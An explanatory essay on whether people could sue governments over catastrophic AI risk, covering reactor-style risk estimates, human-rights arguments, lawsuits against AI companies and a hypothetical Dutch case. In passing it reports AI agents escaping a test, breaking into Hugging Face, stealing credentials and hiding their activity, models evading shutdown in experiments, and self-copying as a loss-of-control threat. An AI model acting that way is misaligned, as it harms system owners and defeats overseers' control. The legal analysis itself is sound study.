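Severe core damage has so far occurred at about two and a half times the benchmark rate. Five reactor cores were severely damaged at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, over a worldwide total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Five events are too few for a precise rate, and newer designs should do better, but the comparison shows that the benchmark is meaningful, because experience can contradict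 it.

#### How engineers estimate the frequency

They begin with something that could start an accident and multiply its frequency by the chance that each safety system fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipe breaks once in 100 years and that two emergency pumps each fail to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing the pipe and both pumps in a given year is

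1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

Now suppose a tenth of the pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps at once, such as a flooded basement. The chance rises tenfold, to about one in 100,000. Similarly, a single tsunami knocked out most of the emergency power at Fukushima in 2011.

#### Why it is hard to copy for AI

An AI developer also uses several layers of protection. It may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add a filter that blocks dangerous answers. If each layer stops 99 per cent of attempts, only one attempt in 10,000 gets through both, but only if the layers fail independently. Mechanical faults don't adapt to safeguards, whereas attackers keep trying until they find a method that defeats both layers, and then they can share it. A model that was itself trying to avoid oversight would create the same difficulty.

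AI also lacks an equivalent of core damage. Most serious releases of radiation from a reactor begin with damaged fuel, so regulators can concentrate on one event that engineers understand. An AI-assisted epidemic and a loss of control over an AI system have no such stage in common. A regulator could perhaps choose a separate event for each and set a maximum frequency for it. For loss of control, the event might be a model copying itself onto computers outside its developer's control. But nobody has decades of failure data for AI systems, as engineers do for valves and pumps.

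A yearly frequency would be the best of these measures for setting the protection people are owed, because it limits the risk that remains after all safeguards, but the worst for checking compliance, because a court couldn't tell whether a developer had met it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends a compromise in which developers use acceptable levels of risk to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

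Governments could use the method before they have the figures by requiring every developer to list the ways its safeguards might fail together and to show an outside expert what it has done about each. A judge could check whether a government had imposed that requirement and whether anyone had read what the developers submitted.

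## How a rights claim over AI catastrophe would fare

As of mid-November 2026, nobody seems to have sued a government over AI catastrophic risk; English-language searches turn up only suits against companies. Legal scholars have set out the argument such a claim would probably use, and at least one senior judge has noticed the parallel with climate change. The Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice in England and Wales, included the Swiss and Shell climate rulings in a 2024 speech about AI "because the problems are related" (*Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary).

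### The argument for a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, made the argument in the *Michigan Journal of International Law* in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Experts don't agree on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but they generally agree that the probability isn't zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it applies to dangerous technologies as well as to the environment.
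3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from grave threats, even when the evidence is uncertain.
4. States must therefore regulate AI development, including by private companies.

A rights claim over AI catastrophe has to be brought against a state, because human rights treaties don't bind companies directly. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a citizen who believes OpenAI threatens her right to life would have to bring her claim against her government for failing to regulate the company.

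#### Is precaution binding?

The 1992 Rio Declaration applies the precautionary principle to environmental damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle has since spread to treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They add that the original purpose of environmental law was to protect human life.

International tribunals have been more hesitant about the precautionary principle, as the professors' own footnotes show. In 1998 the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) wrote that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel also found no authoritative ruling in the principle's favour. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. EU courts go further and treat precaution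 as a general principle that also covers health and safety.

Even where precaution applies, it may only permit a government to act. In the dispute over France's asbestos ban, the WTO's appeal judges accepted that a government may rely on a minority opinion from respected scientists, but France was defending a ban it had already imposed. The strongest wording the professors cite comes from a 2016 case on electronic cigarettes, in which an EU court held that legislators had to act once they knew of serious scientific information about possible risks. That case was also a challenge to existing rules, brought by a seller. A citizen whose government has done nothing needs a precedent for making it act.

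Tătar, the Romanian cyanide case, is such a precedent. A claimant in Europe can rely on it without proving that precaution is a general principle of international law, so the professors' second step goes further than she needs.

#### Is "not zero" enough?

Hardly any disaster has a probability of exactly zero. If "not zero" were the test, the woman who feared that CERN's collider would destroy the Earth could have stopped the collider, and anyone else could stop a project by imagining how it might cause a catastrophe.

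The professors also argue that the threat counts as serious in law because so many leading experts are worried about AI. That is better evidence, but it measures how alarmed the experts are, and they can be alarmed for poor reasons. The professors accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists at all, which puts AI in the hardest of their categories of scientific uncertainty.

A more workable test would combine two requirements courts have already used. The law of the sea tribunal asked for "plausible indications of potential risks". The German judges in the collider case asked for a coherent account of how the harm could happen, which others could test. Biological misuse passes this test fairly easily, because everyone knows that epidemics kill and the dispute is about how much AI would help an attacker. Loss of control has more difficulty passing, because although researchers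 have seen models evade shutdown in experiments, nobody has seen a system that could resist every attempt to stop it, let alone one that used that ability to kill people on a large scale.

A claimant would therefore do better to base her claim on the risk of mass death, including from misuse of AI, than on extinction. She would need to persuade a judge only that AI could contribute to a disaster of a kind that governments already prepare for, not that it could kill everyone.

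#### How far ahead must a state look?

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a global treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must protect people from "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life. In 2022 it decided *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a complaint by Torres Strait islanders about rising seas. Druzin and colleagues cite the decision to show that such a threat can be ten or fifteen years away.

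The decision helps them less than they suggest. The Committee found violations of the islanders' rights to home and family life and to their culture, but not of their right to life, partly because ten to fifteen years left Australia time to protect or relocate them. A government sued over AI could likewise say that it still has time. The claimant would answer that AI progresses much faster than the sea rises, and that a state needs years to set up a testing institute or build up vaccine production.

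#### What would the state owe?

The professors draw on Budayeva v. Russia, a 2008 case about mudslides that hit the town of Tyrnauz, to describe what the duty requires. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life because the authorities had neglected the town's mudslide defences and had no proper warning system. In that line of cases, the Court has said rules for dangerous activities should cover licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision. A legislator could use this list as a checklist for AI.

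Elsewhere the professors go much further, suggesting that states shouldn't let an AI product onto the market until its developers fully understand its possible harms. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, so this standard would amount to a ban. It would also shift the burden of proof from those who fear the product to those who sell it. The professors concede that this reading of precaution doesn't yet have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) declined to adopt it in a 2010 case about a pulp mill.

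The idea has a good reason behind it, however. In a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, ICJ judge Christopher Weeramantry pointed out that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. This is true of AI developers. A court could take this into account without banning anything, by asking whether the government had demanded the developers' test results.

### Objections to the argument

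In *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of precaution forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A ban on advanced AI might prevent an engineered epidemic, but it might also delay the vaccine for a natural one. If a government must avoid every uncertain disaster, it can neither ban AI nor allow it. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and accepts a large margin of safety against them. That reply works well if only one of the options could end in catastrophe, but it is weaker against someone who believes that AI will also prevent catastrophes.

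John McGinnis, another American law professor, argues that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about the existential danger, so regulators should wait until they know more. The professors answer that international law requires measures to be cost-effective, meaning the cheapest way of reaching a given level of safety, but doesn't require the benefits of regulation to exceed its costs. But no one can find the cheapest way of reaching a level of safety until someone has chosen that level, so their answer still depends on the missing standard.

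McGinnis advises governments to wait, but they don't learn more about a danger just by waiting. This is why Cannavacciuolo, the Italian waste case, is relevant. An order to investigate costs little and delays no useful product.

The professors have less to offer on judicial overreach. They accept that states have a margin of appreciation in choosing how to protect life, and they leave the form of regulation to later work. This avoids asking judges to design AI policy, but it doesn't help a judge decide when a government's policy is too weak. People with other aims, such as residents who don't want a data centre next door, could also invoke a broad right to protection from AI catastrophe. A court could limit this by reviewing the government's overall policy but not individual building permits.

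### Lawsuits against AI companies

American claimants have raised the catastrophe argument in court since at least 2023. In June of that year, a proposed class action accused OpenAI of misusing personal data. The claimants also wanted the court to freeze commercial access to the products until, among other things, an independent council could approve their uses, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*.

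In 2025 an AI safety advocate named Hunt sued OpenAI in federal court in Hawaii, after failing to get the state legislature to adopt precautionary rules. He wanted to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. OpenAI called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president, as Hunt recounts in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The court dismissed the case that September for lack of standing, because Hunt's expertise in AI safety didn't give him a personal stake, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). It let him amend most of his claims, but not the one based on the public trust doctrine. That doctrine requires a state to protect certain resources for its people and doesn't apply to companies.

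Two suits in San Francisco followed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026:

- In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) asked a state court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission.
- On 12 November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI under California's unfair competition law, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any model more powerful than their best existing ones, as 24 Chasa's *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията* reports.

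Both sets of claimants say the danger forced them to divert staff and money from other work. If the judges accept this as an injury, an advocacy group could sue over almost any danger it had campaigned against. If they don't, the cases may end like Hunt's.

The November complaint relies heavily on what AI executives have said. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the complaint cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who suggested in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of disastrous outcomes. It also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The 2023 claimants used the same remark, as does Hunt, who admits that Altman was probably joking. A judge should give such statements some weight as evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but very little as estimates of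 its size.

American law helps explain why these claimants sued companies. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally gives people no right to government protection from private violence. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post by a non-lawyer, concludes that the bar for suing companies for reckless endangerment or public nuisance also seems quite high. European law does oblige governments to protect people from private actors, but most of the leading AI developers are in America.

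### A hypothetical claim in The Hague

Suppose that in 2027 a Dutch association with several thousand members sues the Netherlands. The association says the government has known about catastrophic AI risk since it joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but has neither assessed the danger properly nor prepared for it.

#### Who can sue

The association would probably fail if it depended on the European Court of Human Rights. That court doesn't accept an *actio popularis*, a complaint on behalf of the public by someone who isn't personally affected. It made an exception for associations in KlimaSeniorinnen, but said in Cannavacciuolo that the exception covers only climate change. Individual members would have trouble too, because AI threatens them no more than it threatens anyone else.

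Dutch law is more permissive, allowing a foundation or association to go to court to protect the interests of a larger group. The Dutch Supreme Court held in Urgenda that such a body can rely on Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention even if it couldn't complain to Strasbourg itself. The association could therefore have its case heard in The Hague, but if it lost in the Dutch Supreme Court, it probably couldn't take the case any further.

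Britain would be a more obvious target, because Google DeepMind is based in London. But under the UK's Human Rights Act, only a victim as defined by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg can sue. A Dutch citizen would also find it hard to bring a case in Strasbourg against Britain or another foreign country. In Duarte Agostinho, the Court rejected an attempt by young people in Portugal to sue 32 other states over climate change. Verfassungsblog's *The Meaning of Carbon Budget within a Wide Margin of Appreciation* (2024) lists the case as one of two climate complaints the Court ruled inadmissible on the day KlimaSeniorinnen won.

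#### What the 2026 incidents prove

The association would have to show a real and imminent risk to life that the government knew or should have known about. Until 2026, most of the evidence for loss of control came from laboratories. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that about 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity. LASST alleges in its lawsuit that they stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Boston 25 News mentions other recent incidents of agents hacking government websites.

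The Hugging Face incident shows that agents pursuing a goal can break into real systems without being told to, and that a leading developer's attempt to isolate them can fail. The developer may also not be the first to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to the company's technical report of August 2026. A government that relies on developers to report their own failures would have learned of this one late.

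But nobody died, and people regained control. METR, which investigated the attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. The state's lawyer would argue that a serious break-in is still far from thousands of deaths. A judge couldn't work out the probability of a catastrophe from this one incident, just as nobody could work out the probability of a plane crash from one near miss.

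The failure is much stronger evidence of knowledge. In Öneryıldız, the Istanbul rubbish tip case, an expert report was enough to show that the authorities should have known of the danger. The Dutch government would have had both expert assessments and a well-documented failure. The court could then ask what the government did in the following weeks, including whether anyone checked if Dutch hospitals or universities used files from the affected systems and whether a minister asked OpenAI for its findings. If nobody did anything, the association would have good evidence of neglect without estimating any probability.

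The claim would be strongest on cyberattacks, where the danger has already appeared outside the laboratory, and weakest on extinction. If an attack cuts a hospital off from its records, patients may die, so even the cyber part of the claim concerns the right to life.

### A country with no leading developer

The state would argue that it can't do anything about models trained in California. Governments with small emissions make a similar argument in climate cases, usually without much success in The Hague. The Netherlands produces less than half a per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, but scientists can still calculate the effect of a Dutch cut. The IPCC estimates 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, so avoiding 10 million tonnes prevents about 0.0000045°C, which is tiny but adds up with the cuts of many other countries.

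A small emitter can cut its own share of global emissions, but a country without a leading AI developer has no such share of the risk to cut. If the Netherlands banned the training of frontier models, the risk would barely change, because nobody trains the leading models there. This is a stronger defence against a duty to slow AI development than any a small emitter has against a duty to cut emissions.

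A state has a duty to protect people from the consequences of a danger even if it didn't cause that danger. Russia didn't cause the mudslides in Budayeva, but it had to maintain the dams and warn the residents. The Netherlands can protect its own hospitals and power grid, check orders for synthetic DNA and prepare for epidemics, whoever built the model that makes an attack possible. The Bonaire judges drew a similar distinction when they ordered the state to adapt the island to warming as well as to set emission targets. The association should therefore put most of its effort into the part of the danger that the Netherlands can control.

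The Dutch government also has influence over AI development abroad, even though the Netherlands has no leading developer. ASML, based near Eindhoven, is the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the government licenses their export. Judges would be very reluctant to interfere with those licensing decisions for the sake of AI safety. But in October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court told the government to reassess its licence for exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel, while finding that a lower court had gone too far by making the assessment itself. A judge could similarly ask whether the government had considered catastrophic risk when it set its policy on chip machines, and leave the decision to ministers.

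The climate cases suggest one more basis for responsibility. Bluwstein reads KlimaSeniorinnen as holding a state responsible for what its people consume, including the emissions from producing it abroad. On a similar view, a country that uses American AI models would share responsibility for the danger they create. But that share couldn't be calculated, because the danger from a chatbot subscription can't be measured the way the carbon footprint of a tonne of imported steel can. Public purchasing is easier to judge, because a government could refuse to buy models whose developers don't allow outside testing, and anyone could check the contracts.

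The state's last defence would be that the European Commission supervises the most capable models. That would excuse the government from building a second supervisor for the same companies, but not from protecting hospitals. The Strasbourg court also held in 1999, in a case about voting rights in Gibraltar, that a state does not escape its Convention duties merely by transferring powers to the EU.

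### The KlimaSeniorinnen criteria applied to AI

The European Court of Human Rights wrote its five criteria for climate policy, but a Dutch judge in a case about AI risk would still find them useful as a description of careful government.

The first criterion is a date for carbon neutrality, together with a carbon budget or an equivalent. Almost none of this applies to AI. Carbon neutrality is the point at which emissions and removals balance, but AI has no comparable point at which the danger stops growing, and no total to divide among countries. The closest equivalent would be a limit on risk that the state sets for itself.

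Interim targets carry over only partly from climate to AI. A climate target marks a point on a path of falling emissions, but nobody can say how far the risk of an AI catastrophe should have fallen by 2030. A government can still schedule its own work, such as a national assessment within a year, a working system for reporting incidents by the following summer, and regular exercises in which hospitals operate without their computers. These steps are useful, but a state could complete them all on time while the danger grew.

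The third criterion is evidence that the state has met its targets. This works if an inspector can check the targets by visiting a laboratory or reading an incident log, but not if the target is a probability.

The duty to update targets using the best available evidence matters more for AI than for the climate. An assessment of emissions policy may stay useful for several years, but an AI assessment written in early 2025 would have missed the models that broke into outside systems in 2026. A judge might reasonably expect the government to review its AI assessment at least once a year and after every serious incident.

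Finally, a state must act in good time, appropriately and consistently, and this requirement would apply to AI almost unchanged. A court would not need a measure of AI risk to notice inconsistency. A government that warned of catastrophic harm at a summit, then cut the staff who were supposed to study it, would have to explain the contradiction.

### Three orders the association could ask for

| Order | What the judge would have to decide | How the court could check it | Main weakness |
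|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the yearly probability of catastrophe below a fixed figure | How much risk people must accept | It couldn't | The state doesn't control most of the risk |
| Set and publish a national risk limit | Whether the state must choose a figure | Read the limit and the reasons for it | The state can choose a lenient figure |
| Assess the danger, monitor it and update the plan | Whether the state has been careful | Examine reports, staffing, contracts and incident logs | The state may produce paperwork and do little else |

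#### A maximum probability

If the association asked the court to limit the risk of catastrophe to one in 10,000 a year, the request would almost certainly fail. Even if the risk stayed constant, a court that relied only on the absence of catastrophes would have to wait about 30,000 years to be 95 per cent confident that the state was keeping to the limit. It could turn to forecasters, but their estimates differ too much to settle the matter. The judge would also have to choose the figure herself, because no government or scientific body has agreed on one.

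#### A limit the state sets for itself

The Dutch government already sets numerical limits on some deadly risks. Under its flood standards, it aims to ensure by 2050 that nobody living behind a dyke has more than a one in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. For homes near hazardous industrial sites, the limit is one in a million.

Neither number can be applied directly to AI. In a country of 18 million people, a yearly risk of one in 100,000 for each person could mean 180 separate deaths a year, or a one in 100,000 chance each year that everyone dies. Most people would consider the second much worse, although each person's risk is the same.

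Dutch guidance on chemical plants long dealt with this by demanding a much lower probability for larger accidents:

maximum yearly frequency = 0.001 ÷ (number of deaths)²

An accident that kills 10 people may then happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 1,000 people at most once in a billion years. For 10 million deaths, the limit is once in 100 million billion years, which is millions of times the age of the universe. No developer could show that its model was that safe. Somebody would have to choose a limit between this one and the flood standard, and that choice belongs to a parliament.

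A judge could order the government to set a limit on AI risk without choosing the limit herself. Once the government had published one, she could check whether its policies were consistent with it, as the German Constitutional Court did with parliament's temperature goal. If the government accepted a risk from AI a thousand times higher than its limit for floods, it would have to explain why.

The state would have a better excuse for not setting a limit on the risk of AI catastrophe than Switzerland had for not setting a carbon budget. No country has set such a limit, and experts can't yet calculate whether a government is keeping to one. A Dutch court might recommend a limit, but it probably wouldn't order one.

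#### Assessment, monitoring and updating

This order has the best chance because it resembles what Strasbourg told Italy to do about toxic waste. The association could ask the court to require the state to:

- publish an assessment of cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control within a year, with a plan for each;
- find people who can evaluate frontier models, and seek access to the developers' test results;
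- collect reports of incidents that affect Dutch systems;
- review the plan every year and after any serious incident.

The court could check each of these without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. It could ask for the assessment, its writers' names and qualifications, the letters to developers and the incident log. If a company refused to share its results, the government could document the refusal and explain what it did next. Some material would have to stay secret, since a detailed list of weaknesses in the power grid would help an attacker, but a judge could still establish that the work existed and was recent.

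A government could satisfy much of this order with a long report that nobody acts on. To prevent that, the judge could require the government to give reasons whenever it rejected a precaution that its own experts recommended. If those experts advised compulsory checks on synthetic DNA and the minister refused because of the cost, the court could review that refusal using the state's own files, asking what the checks would cost and whether anyone had considered a cheaper version.
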